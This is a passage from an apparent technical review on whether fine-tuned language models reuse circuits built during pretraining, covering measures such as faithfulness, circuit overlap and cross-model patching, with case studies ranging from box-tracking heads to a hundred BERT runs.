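Ablating the function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. Ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads had about as little effect as ablating random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same order of importance in three newer models. However, the two that grew in depth during training or ran their layers repeatedly depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one.

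A fine-tuned model usually gets the question with no examples, so it may have little need for the attention heads that process few-shot examples. A pretrained model could have a good mechanism for the task but a poor few-shot score because it processes the examples poorly. Ranking models by few-shot performance therefore ranks them partly by a skill that fine-tuning makes unnecessary.

A model may use several mechanisms for a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided individual tasks into variants and searched for a circuit on each. A circuit found on one variant often did not explain the model's behaviour on another. A few-shot score of 60% could therefore come from several mechanisms, and fine-tuning might keep only some of them.

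### Whether fine-tuning keeps the mechanism

One way to look for a change is to compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned one. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA to about the accuracy they reached with five examples in the prompt. With the examples, the early layers of Llama-3-8B grouped the questions by subject, and the agreement between groups and subjects reached 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. After fine-tuning, the early layers mixed the subjects more, while the late layers grouped the questions more clearly by answer.

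The internal structure really does differ at similar accuracy, but fine-tuning may not explain all of the difference. The original model also grouped the questions poorly by subject when its prompt contained no examples, with an agreement below 0.27, so much of the contrast in the early layers could come from the prompt.

The same problem affects the first experiment in *IA2*, where Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) found that few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples produce different activations, especially in the middle layers. In their second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they first trained a model to reproduce, without examples in the prompt, the activations it had with them, and then fine-tuned it as usual. With four training examples, Qwen3-4B reached 90.4% on movie-review sentiment this way, compared with 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.4% with prompting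 alone. The gains on other tasks were mostly smaller. So the few-shot computation was useful, and ordinary fine-tuning on so little data had largely failed to recover it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed the circuits themselves through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each connection e in the network, they used activation patching to measure its causal effect I(e), the amount by which the model's output changes when they intervene on that connection. The *circuit distance* between the model before and after training is

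CD = Σ_e | I_before(e) − I_after(e) |

which they then rescale so that tasks are comparable. It is zero if every connection matters exactly as much as it did before.

In one task, Chen and colleagues had a model finish sentences like "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun. The pretrained model already got more than 85% of these right. They report that fine-tuning still changed the circuit drastically, "replacing numerous critical components", although one would expect little change when the model already does this well.

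They measure this with distances rather than counts of replaced components, and the same distance can result from replacement or strengthening. Suppose a circuit has two connections with effects 0.6 and 0.3. If fine-tuning strengthens both by 50%, they become 0.9 and 0.45, and the distance is 0.45. If instead the weaker one drops to 0.075 and a new connection appears with an effect of 0.225, the distance is also 0.45. Only the second case involves replacement, because most of the weaker connection's effect has moved to the new one. Prakash and colleagues' box-tracking models would also show a sizeable distance, even though their inherited heads mostly got better at the functions they already had.

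Some of the distance may be noise from the circuit search. When Chen and colleagues extracted circuits from two random fifths of the pronoun data, the rank correlation between the two circuits' attention parts was only about 0.68.

The same paper has evidence that initial accuracy does carry some information about what fine-tuning will change. These are the average distances in Mistral-7B for three tasks it was good at beforehand and three it was bad at, in units of 0.00001:

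| Tasks | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, sentiment, Winogrande (commonsense) | above 70% | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| The same, using only questions already answered correctly | 100% | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Boolean logic, arithmetic, syntactic agreement | below 40% | 1.64 | 0.92 |

In attention, the circuits for tasks with low initial accuracy moved about two thirds further than the others, and the two groups don't overlap, though they do in the MLP layers. Six tasks are not many, but someone who knew only the initial accuracies would have done better than chance at guessing which attention circuits would move most. In the middle row, the circuits moved nearly as much as before even though there was nothing left to learn, and accuracy fell by three to seven points. High initial accuracy therefore makes a large change less likely, but it doesn't mean that the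 circuit will stay the same.

Attention components generally moved more than MLP components, although the MLP distance was slightly larger for the pronoun task (0.95 against 0.89). The totals are hard to compare because each attention head has its own weight matrices and there are far more heads than MLP components, a problem avoided by comparing tasks within each type. On two factual tasks, the average distance was 1.17 for attention and 0.44 for MLP components. On two pattern-following tasks, such as reversing a list, it was 1.59 for attention and 0.79 for MLP components. Chen and colleagues connect this with the common view that MLP layers store facts and attention carries out skills.

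If that holds more widely, fine-tuning should preserve the pretrained mechanism fairly well in closed-book question answering. Yet few-shot performance on that task predicted fine-tuned accuracy no better than chance. The two results come from different models, so the evidence is only suggestive, but a mechanism can stay in place without explaining why one model ends up more accurate than another.

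*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) focused on tasks where fine-tuning clearly improves performance. Fine-tuning produced new circuits, and changes in the connections between components mattered more than changes in the components themselves. "Keeping the mechanism" is therefore ambiguous, because a model can keep the same attention heads while the connections between them change.

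### Where the fine-tuned accuracy comes from

Suppose a model's few-shot performance is 60%, its fine-tuned accuracy is 90%, and the circuit it used before fine-tuning is still there. The extra 30 points could come from that circuit working more reliably or from a new mechanism alongside it. A new mechanism could also now be producing the original 60 points. Researchers have to intervene inside the fine-tuned model to find out, as Prakash and colleagues did.

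Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this indirectly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while training only the 800 components of its pretrained arithmetic circuit, and compared the result with training 800 components chosen at random. The pretrained circuit had no substantial advantage. If fine-tuned accuracy came mainly from improving that circuit, one would expect training it to work better than training random parts of the network. But this isn't decisive, because the old circuit keeps running when its weights are frozen, and the randomly chosen components could have learned to feed it better inputs. (Training the components of a circuit found *after* ordinary fine-tuning did work better, which is why Chen and colleagues want methods that forecast the later circuit.)

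Zeng and colleagues report fine-tuned accuracies for 50 models but no circuits. Chen and colleagues report circuits for only two pretrained models, which is too few to show whether models with better few-shot performance reuse more of their pretrained mechanisms when fine-tuned.

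## What counts as reuse of a pretrained mechanism

We need a rule for counting reuse before we can say that one fine-tuned model reuses more of its pretraining than another. Reuse means that the model's success depends causally on a mechanism built during pretraining, but "mechanism" and "depends" are both ambiguous. A mechanism could be a set of attention heads, the connections between them, or the functions they perform. The model's success could depend on a mechanism because the finished model still uses it, or because the mechanism was necessary for fine-tuning to reach a solution that no longer uses it.

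Researchers have settled these questions in different ways, and some of their disagreements about fine-tuning come from that. It helps to separate four grades of reuse:

| Grade | What has to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same components | The heads and MLP layers that matter for the behaviour before fine-tuning also matter after it | Ablating them in both models, with random components as a control |
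| 2. Same connections | The same links between those components matter | Patching or ablating single links in both models |
| 3. Same jobs | Each component contributes the same thing to the computation | Swapping activations between the two models |
| 4. Needed for learning | Without the mechanism, fine-tuning would have failed or taken longer | Removing the mechanism first, then fine-tuning |

Grades 2 and 3 require grade 1. Grade 4 is independent of the others, because a pretrained mechanism could speed up fine-tuning and then fall out of use, or it could survive intact even though fine-tuning would have built an equally good one just as fast.

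*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning may shift the useful heads to later layers. The fine-tuned model then uses different heads for a kind of job the pretrained model already did. This fails grades 1 to 3 as defined here, but might still pass grade 4.

### How to measure each grade

For grade 1, a convenient measure is the faithfulness score in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026):

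Faithfulness(C, M) = F(C | M) / F(M)

F(M) is the performance of the whole model M, and F(C | M) is its performance when only the circuit C is active. If C was identified in the pretrained model and M is the fine-tuned model, a ratio F(C | M)/F(M) near 1 means that the components in C are enough to produce nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance.

Even if C is enough, the fine-tuned model may not need it, so one should also ablate C and see what the model loses. This requires a control, because removing a large part of a network does damage wherever it is. On a multiple-choice task about colours, Li and Subramani ablated a circuit in late pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with a billion weights. Accuracy fell from between 93% and 98% to about 29%. Ablating random components of the same total size lowered it to between 38% and 63%, and with a smaller circuit,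 random ablation did as much damage as ablating the circuit.

The same model shows why "the pretrained mechanism" has to mean the one in the exact checkpoint where fine-tuning starts. The necessity score of its circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences was between 50% and 70% for most of pretraining, but between 9% and 13% after the last stage.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in any such ablation, including what value replaces the removed activation, at which tokens, and whether the ablation removes single connections or whole components. Comparing two models requires making the same choices for both.

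Another common measure is the overlap between circuits found separately in the two models. If A and B are the two sets of components, the usual version is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

One measure of overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no components in common.

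The index also works for grade 2, with connections in place of components. Each component's input is the running total of earlier components' outputs. A connection from head a to head b matters if replacing a's contribution to b's input, and nowhere else, changes the model's answer. A large model has too many connections to patch one at a time, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once from gradients (how fast the output changes with each activation) and keep the connections with the largest estimates.

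The estimates depend on the altered sentence that supplies the replacement activations. With a harder alteration of the name task, Kong and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.39 between a model and its further-trained version, compared with 0.19 or less in their main results. The networks were the same, so a single overlap figure may not reliably measure the amount of reuse.

For grade 3, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary patching moves an activation between two runs of one model on different sentences. Cross-model patching gives the pretrained and fine-tuned models the same sentence, then replaces a head's output in the pretrained model with the same head's output from the fine-tuned model. If the pretrained model improves, it can use what the fine-tuned head supplies, so the two models must encode that information in compatible ways.

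Heads can be compatible without doing the same job, especially near the output. Any head that writes "apple" in the right format will help a model that should answer "apple", regardless of how the head found the word. Testing whether heads do the same job therefore also requires evidence of what information each head carries, which Prakash and colleagues obtained with specially designed pairs of passages. One passage puts a book, a cup and a computer in boxes A, B and C, and asks about box C. Another puts a document, a pot and a cross in boxes X, Y and Z, and asks about box X. The researchers then copy the output of some heads from the first run into the second. The answer changes to "computer" if those heads carry the object itself, or to "cross", the third object in the second passage, if they carry its place in the list.

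Grade 4 needs an experiment on the training process. Take two copies of the pretrained model, reset the mechanism to random weights in one and an equal number of other components in the other, and fine-tune both. After t steps of fine-tuning, the mechanism's contribution is

D(t) = A_control(t) − A_removed(t)

where each A is the accuracy of the corresponding copy. Grade 4 holds at time t if D(t) is clearly above zero.

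The closest real experiment is *What Survives the Reset* by Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), though it studies a second round of pretraining and measures perplexity. They trained a small language model on 100 million words of English, replaced its vocabulary and everything tied to it, and trained it on another 30 million words. It reached a perplexity of 70.9, against 88.4 for a model that started from random weights. They suspected that the improvement came from a circuit of four induction heads and two heads that prepare their input by marking each token with the one before it.

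Resetting these six heads and the network's bottom layer before the second round left only 6% of the advantage. Resetting the bottom layer and six random heads left 28%, so much of the loss came from the bottom layer, which the circuit also needs. The comparison is cleaner when the bottom layer is not reset. In that case, resetting the circuit's heads left 59% of the advantage, and resetting six random heads left 97%.

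The circuit therefore passes grade 4 at 30 million words. In a longer run, the pretrained model's advantage peaked at about 30%, then shrank to about 4% after 100 million words as the model without pretraining formed its own induction heads. For a given model and task, whether a circuit passes grade 4 can depend on when D(t) is measured, because D(t) can be large early on and close to zero later.

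The definition of reuse includes slower learning as well as failure. In the small networks of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), several heads did the same job, and ablating any one of them reduced performance by at most 1%. Each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly. A test that counted only failure would miss that the extra heads sped up learning.

Fittschen and colleagues also give a reason to treat grade 1 as evidence of inheritance. They repeated the second round three times with different data order and vocabulary. When the starting network was random, the induction heads formed in entirely different places across the three runs (an average overlap of 0). When the network had already been trained on English in the first round, the average overlap was 0.83, and the heads common to all three runs were exactly those from the first round. At least in this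 architecture, heads are very unlikely to end up in the same places by coincidence.

### Evidence that is easy to mistake for reuse

A small change in the weights doesn't establish that fine-tuning reused a pretrained mechanism, though it is a tempting proxy because it is easy to measure. In the arithmetic experiments of *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, LoRA trained less than 2% as many weights as full fine-tuning, but the connections in the circuits still changed considerably, in much the same pattern as with full fine-tuning.

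A head with unchanged weights can still behave differently if its inputs change. Gupta and colleagues took the heads that make an assistant model follow misleading hints and restored their query and output weights to those of the base model. (Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it writes.) The assistant still followed hints about as often, which suggests that the change from base model to assistant was not in those weights. But they note that a copied head still reads its inputs from the other layers of the model it is copied into. In a separate comparison of two later training stages, they kept the weights fixed and swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers. This moved each version's sensitivity to a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

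Similar representations before and after fine-tuning aren't reliable evidence of reuse either. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, and separately estimated which components the fine-tuned model's answers depended on. The layers that changed most were largely not the layers where the important components were concentrated. A layer that looks unchanged may therefore still perform its pretrained function, or it may have little to do with the task.

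The last substitute is information that one can read out of a model, for example with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations. Suppose a probe can predict from the middle layers of our story model whether the receiver is a man or a woman, both before and after fine-tuning. Both models contain that information, but they may never use it to choose a name. Testing whether they do requires changing the information and seeing whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues measure the presence and use of information separately. They read a provisional answer out of each layer to see how much task information it holds, and use a causal method to find the components that affect the answer.

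### Tracking boxes, names and sums

The box-tracking models are the best-known case of reuse, but whether they pass grade 1 depends on the measure. They show strong reuse when measured by faithfulness, the share of a model's accuracy that a circuit recovers when run alone. Llama-7B's circuit of 72 heads recovers 88% or 89% of the accuracy of the two arithmetic-tuned versions, while random circuits of the same size score about zero. The circuit recovers 97% in a third version, tuned on conversations, but that version was barely better than the original at the task.

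Prakash and colleagues found circuits separately in the original model and in Goat-7B, the version tuned with LoRA. The 175-head Goat-7B circuit contains 54 of the original circuit's 72 heads, counted by the role each plays. That is three quarters of the original circuit, but the Jaccard index is only 54/193, or 0.28. Even if all 72 heads had reappeared, the index could not have exceeded 72/175, or 0.41, because added heads lower the index.

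Many of the heads that joined the circuit during fine-tuning could apparently already help with this task in the original model. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat-7B's larger circuit inside the original Llama-7B, it scored 77%, while the full Llama-7B scored 66%, so other parts of the original model were apparently lowering its accuracy.

The evidence for grade 3 is also good. The test with the two passages showed that, in all four models, the heads in the middle of the circuit carry the object's place in the list, and the heads at the end use this to fetch the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from the arithmetic-tuned models into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned level. They could not establish the function of one small group of heads, so it is still unclear whether that group does the same job in each model.

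Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) found much the same in GPT-2 small in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They fine-tuned it on the Mary-and-John sentences themselves. The model already preferred the right name nearly every time, so fine-tuning mostly increased its margin, the difference between its scores for the right name and the repeated one. The margin rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes through the data and to 26.8 after a hundred.

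Most of this came from the original heads performing their existing functions more strongly. After three passes, the original circuit's margin was within 2.2 of the enlarged circuit's 11.5, and after a hundred it was within 0.4 of 26.7. The circuit grew from 1.92% to 2.68% of the network, mostly by adding heads that duplicated existing functions. One head changed function. In the original model it was a backup that copied the name only when the main heads were missing, but after fine-tuning it always copied the name. This head meets grade 1 if backups count as part of the circuit, but it does not meet grade 3.

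*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* reports a different picture. Its main model was Pythia-1.4B, and its tasks were ones the model did badly, such as adding and subtracting numbers, continuing a sequence or finding a least common multiple. At several checkpoints during fine-tuning, it kept the 5% of connections with the highest estimated effects and counted changes from one checkpoint to the next:

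Δ_S = (1/n) Σ_t Δs_{t→t+1} / S_0

Here S_0 is the number of components or connections in the initial circuit, Δs is the number that changed between two neighbouring checkpoints, and n is the number of steps between checkpoints. Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components, so much of the old circuit survived when judged by grade 1, but much less when judged by grade 2.

| | Boxes | Names | Arithmetic |
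|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Llama-7B | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B |
| Fine-tuned on | Arithmetic | The name task itself | The arithmetic tasks themselves |
| Accuracy before | 66% | About 99% | 10% to 47% |
| Accuracy after | 82% | Near the ceiling from the start | 70% to 99% |
| What the study compared | Heads and their jobs | Heads and their jobs | Components and connections |
| Main result | Old circuit gives 88% to 89% of the accuracy | Old circuit gives most of the margin | Connections change 2 to 3 times as much as components |

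(The accuracies after arithmetic training are for the largest LoRA setting.)

Part of the gap between components and connections comes from how they are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps at least one of its connections. If a head with ten connections exchanges six of them for others, that counts as twelve connection changes, six removed and six added, but no component changes. The rate is also averaged over successive checkpoints, so a connection that drops out and comes back counts twice, even though it is in both the first and final circuits. The rate therefore doesn't measure overlap between the base and fine-tuned models, and it can't be compared with the 0.28 for boxes.

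The choice of task probably matters too. The arithmetic paper argues that earlier studies used tasks the model already did well, or general training data, so fine-tuning had a working mechanism to strengthen. A model that gets 10% of sums right may have no such mechanism. The circuits found before arithmetic training were still more than 70% faithful, because faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Some of the connections that disappeared may therefore have helped produce the wrong answers, in which case their loss is weak evidence about what happens to a working mechanism.

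I don't think starting accuracy explains the whole disagreement, since Chen and colleagues saw circuits change on tasks their models had already mastered. The box models also differ from the others because nobody trained them on boxes. Training on sums puts direct pressure on whatever computes sums, but arithmetic training puts no direct pressure on the box circuit. Neither the box study nor the name study counted changed connections the way the arithmetic study did, so running the same measurements on all three would show how much of the difference is real. None of the three studies removed the old circuit before fine-tuning, so none of them tested grade 4.

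### Models retrained to fill in masked words

Kong and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison between tasks because they used one method throughout. They compared two left-to-right models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, with their retrained versions. They examined only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, to avoid comparing a working computation with a failing one.

Two of the four tasks, completing the Mary-and-John sentences and naming a year later than a given one, can be solved using only the text to the left of the answer. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and in infilling, it must supply a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.

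Besides the overlap in connections, they computed the average depth of each circuit:

Depth = Σ_l l · A_l / Σ_l A_l

where l is the layer number and A_l is the total estimated importance of the circuit's components in that layer.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen pair | Overlap, LLaMA pair | Depth, Qwen pair | Depth, LLaMA pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.193 | 0.088 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 0.054 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
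| Countdown | 0.008 | 0.032 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 0.018 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves more of the old circuit when the task suits left-to-right processing. Changes in the depth of the important computation support this conclusion. On Countdown and infilling, it moved about ten layers towards the input in both pairs, while on the names task it moved slightly towards the output. The year task falls in between.

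The overlaps support them less well. In the Qwen pair, the infilling circuit kept a larger share of its connections than the names circuit did. The LLaMA pair has the expected order, but all its overlaps are low. Low overlap is weak evidence of a new mechanism because circuit searches can find different circuits even in a single model.

For the name task, an ablation is more informative than the overlap. When Kong and colleagues removed the connections that the two circuits shared, accuracy fell to 28.1%, compared with 92.4% when they removed the same number of random unshared connections. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the shared part, even though it was small, which is good evidence for grade 2. The evidence on grade 3 is weak. In the retrained Qwen model, the most important components aligned less clearly with people's names than before, which might mean that their functions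 had changed. This is a readout of the kind discussed above, and Kong and colleagues treat it only as a diagnostic.

Retraining also simultaneously changed the data, the objective and how the model generates text. So the pattern across tasks may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning, where the model still generates text from left to right.

### A bypassed circuit and a repurposed one

Two invented cases show how the grades can differ. In the first, a pretrained model correctly names the receiver in 70% of our stories, using a circuit like the one in GPT-2 small. Fine-tuning builds a separate route through the MLP layers that gives the right answer in 92% of the stories, including all of those the old circuit gets right. The old circuit still runs exactly as before, but the new route's output is strong enough to determine the model's answer whenever the two disagree.

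The fine-tuned model scores 92%, and it still scores 92% if we ablate the pretrained model's circuit, so it doesn't need that circuit to reach this accuracy. If we instead ablate everything except the old circuit, the model scores 70%. The faithfulness is then 0.70/0.92, or 0.76, and we might report that old components account for three quarters of the performance. Swapping the old heads' outputs between the two models changes nothing because the outputs are identical, so the heads still perform the same functions.

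The ablation could still be harmless because the old circuit and the new route can each compensate for the loss of the other. To check, we could patch the old heads with their outputs from a different story, so that those outputs favor a wrong name. If the old circuit still contributes, the model's preference for the right name should at least weaken. If that preference barely changes, fine-tuning has bypassed the old circuit, and the model's success isn't reuse in the sense of grades 1 to 3. The box-tracking models pass this kind of test, since their answers changed accordingly when Prakash and colleagues patched the inherited heads with information about a different position.

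In grade 4, the bypassed circuit might have provided signals that helped train the new route, or it might have slowed that training by leaving fewer errors to learn from.

In the second case, we fine-tune the same pretrained model to name the giver instead. Fine-tuning reverses one step of the old circuit, so that attention now goes towards the repeated name rather than away from it. The same heads and nearly all the same connections matter. Whether the heads do the same jobs depends on how we describe those jobs. The last group of heads still copies whichever name it attends to, but it no longer copies the name that occurs only once.

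Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". The model originally favoured the right name by a margin of 3.55. After five passes through the training data, it favoured the repeated name by 11.06. The changes were mostly in the original circuit. The heads that used to copy the right name now promoted the repeated one, and the heads that used to turn attention away from the repeated name had almost no effect. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the model on correct sentences, a circuit similar to the original came back. The weights may still have held much of the old mechanism, but showing that would take a comparison with a model that never had it.

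In the small models of *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, learning to refuse a task also built directly on the circuitry the models already had for their tasks. Refusing a task is a different behaviour from doing it, even if both begin by recognising which task the user wants. A researcher who counts only the heads that recognise the task will find reuse, but may not if they count the whole path to the answer. To test whether heads keep the same jobs, researchers therefore need to write down what each head does before they look at the fine-tuned model, because afterwards they could nearly always find a description loose enough to fit the head in both models.

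## How different mechanisms reach the same fine-tuned accuracy

Accuracy measures only how many answers are right, so models that use different mechanisms can have the same accuracy. Two models that each score 92% may get different questions right. If they give identical answers on the test set, they may still disagree on other questions. Even two models that agreed on every possible input could work differently inside, as two correct methods of long division do. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary fine-tuning produces equally accurate models with different mechanisms, and how much those mechanisms differ.

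### Five routes to one score

Suppose again that several fine-tuned models name the receiver correctly in 92% of our stories. Fine-tuning could have produced this accuracy in at least five ways.

| Route | What fine-tuning did | What became of the pretrained circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | The heads that already picked out the receiver now do so more reliably | In use, doing the same job |
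| Rewiring | Many of the same heads take part, but information passes between them along new connections | Partly in use |
| Adding a thin layer | The pretrained circuit names the giver, and a few new neurons turn its answer into the other name | In use, with its answer altered afterwards |
| Recruiting unused capacity | Heads that had little to do with such stories learned to name the receiver | Perhaps intact, but no longer needed |
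| Learning a shortcut | Nearly all the training stories mention the receiver last, and the model learned to give the last name | Depends on what the shortcut uses |

Prakash and colleagues' box-tracking models are the clearest case of strengthening, and the Pythia models trained on arithmetic are the clearest case of rewiring. "Shortcut" describes what the model computes, while the other labels describe where the computation came from. A model can therefore learn a shortcut by making a small addition to an existing circuit, as happened in one of the experiments below.

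### A hundred versions of BERT

The best-known evidence comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned the same pretrained language model, BERT, 100 times on natural language inference. In this task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out examples.

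McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on a diagnostic set, which includes questions designed so that a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. One such shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. It fails when "The doctor visited the lawyer" is followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on questions where this shortcut fails, and from 0% to 66% on the simplest kind, where the subject and object swap places. Every model scored at least 93% on questions where the shortcut gives the right answer.

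So an ordinary accuracy of about 84% covers models that nearly always fall for the shortcut and models that resist it about half the time. (Even the best of them are not good at this, since guessing would give 50%.)

McCoy and colleagues observed only the models' answers. Different answers prove that the models compute different functions, but their mechanisms could still be very similar. For example, all 100 models might contain both a mechanism for comparing words and a mechanism for grammar, and differ only in how strongly each one affects the answer.

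Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 models and compared their weights. For two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, they formed mixtures

θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

for values of α between 0 and 1, and measured each mixture's loss L, the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss rises on the way from one model to the other, there is a barrier between them, with height

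BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max_α [ L(θ_α) − α L(θ_A) − (1 − α) L(θ_B) ]

The distance between two models was the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. Sorting the models by this distance produced two groups. The larger group averaged 84.4% accuracy on ordinary examples and 30.1% on questions where the word-overlap shortcut fails. The other group, of 12 models, averaged 83.9% and 9.6%.

Models in the larger group also tend to make an error of their own, wrongly predicting that a sentence implies any clause inside it. For example, they would predict that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". Juneja and colleagues therefore describe one group as sensitive to grammar and the other as treating a sentence like an unordered bag of words. They infer this from diagnostic questions and the geometry of the weights, and did not trace any circuits.

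Two similar groups appeared among 100 BERT models trained to recognise paraphrased questions. Models well inside a group moved further into it as training went on, so longer training doesn't necessarily bring the strategies together. But models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, did better on the diagnostic questions and formed no clear groups.

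The two groups also differed slightly in accuracy. The gap of half a percentage point on ordinary examples is tiny in practice, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, compared with 1.9 times for the gap on the diagnostic questions. Someone who knew a model's exact accuracy could therefore have made a fair guess at its group, but nobody could have known that accuracy before fine-tuning, because all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights. Any predictor computed from those weights and the training data would give every run the same value, so it could at best forecast how often each strategy turns up.

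In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten of these models that did best on the word-overlap questions and the ten that did worst. They stitched pairs together, so that the early layers of one model fed the later layers of another. If the later layers can use what the early layers produce, the stitched model should still do well on ordinary examples.

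The stitched model kept its accuracy, almost regardless of the pairing, as long as no more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model. Beyond that point, stitching a good model to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, while stitching two good ones or two bad ones reduced it hardly at all. This version of BERT has 12 layers, so the two kinds of model become incompatible in roughly the last three.

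This is direct evidence that models with nearly equal accuracy differ internally, and Brown and colleagues found it without using any diagnostic questions in the stitching test. It doesn't show which heads are involved or what they compute, but it fits the idea that all the models build much the same features and differ in how the final layers use them. If so, two models with different strategies could share most of what they inherited from pretraining, and "different mechanisms" would describe only the final steps in producing the answer.

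### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can't be sure which shortcuts natural training text contains, so some have added their own to training data. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) added a 3-by-3-pixel box to pictures of common objects and made its position depend on the object. A network could then recognise a plane from either the plane itself or the box's position.

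In one experiment, they trained networks on data in which 80% of the pictures had a box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without boxes. Some networks had ordinary fine-tuning with a low learning rate. For others, Lubana and colleagues used a method of their own, which also trains on pictures with boxes. It pushes the weights to the far side of a loss barrier and makes the network's features similar whether or not a box is present. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

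| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| Box where the object predicts it | 98.4% | 70.0% |
| Box in a random place | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Box in its predicted place, but a random object | 90.9% | 9.7% |

(In the last row, the "right" answer is the object that the box indicates. Guessing would give 10%.)

The two kinds of network differ in accuracy by a tenth of a point on the target task, which is pictures without boxes. When a picture has a box, one kind answers according to the box, almost regardless of the rest of the picture, and the other ignores the box. Lubana and colleagues define mechanisms by this sort of behaviour, and count two networks' mechanisms as similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' performance unharmed. So they too inferred mechanisms from the networks' answers and did not trace them.

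The two networks have almost identical accuracies, and they may recognise the objects in the same way. The target pictures contain no boxes, so following boxes can't have produced the 69.9%. The networks differ because one kept a mechanism from its first training that the target task never uses. Accuracy on the target task doesn't show whether fine-tuning erased such a mechanism.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, planted a shortcut and then looked inside the model. They pretrained a small transformer on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get every training example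 right without counting b at all:

answer = (number of a's) + 1

The shortcut gives the correct answer, 3, for "abbab", which has two a's and three b's. It gives 2 for "abbbb", instead of the correct 4. The fine-tuned model did well only on strings that kept the planted pattern, as expected if it was using the shortcut.

Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is a small transformation, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). In this case, g adds one. If this account is right, removing g should bring back f. When the model was fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's, and its performance on the new task fell correspondingly. A probe could still read the number of a's from the model's intermediate layers.

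Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment on a transformer whose counting program they had written directly into the weights, which makes its attention easy to interpret. After fine-tuning to count b, its attention still went mostly to the a's. It shifted only when they combined a higher learning rate with strings that lacked the planted pattern. In the pretrained model, more training on b beforehand also helped attention shift, provided at least some of the fine-tuning strings lacked the pattern. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities, but the exceptions suggest that this depends on the learning rate and on whether a shortcut works on the fine-tuning data.

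The models in these experiments are small and their tasks artificial. Jain and colleagues also tested models that write short children's stories. They took a model that could write plot twists and fine-tuned it not to, until only 12% of its stories had one. A comparison model whose pretraining data contained no twists also produced them 12% of the time. When both were then trained on stories with twists, the first reached 56% after 30 steps and the second 31%. These percentages look like fractions of 16 stories, so that gap could be chance. The loss curves are better evidence, because the models that could once write twists got to a loss within 30 to 300 steps that the comparison models never reached.

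### Training different heads in the same model

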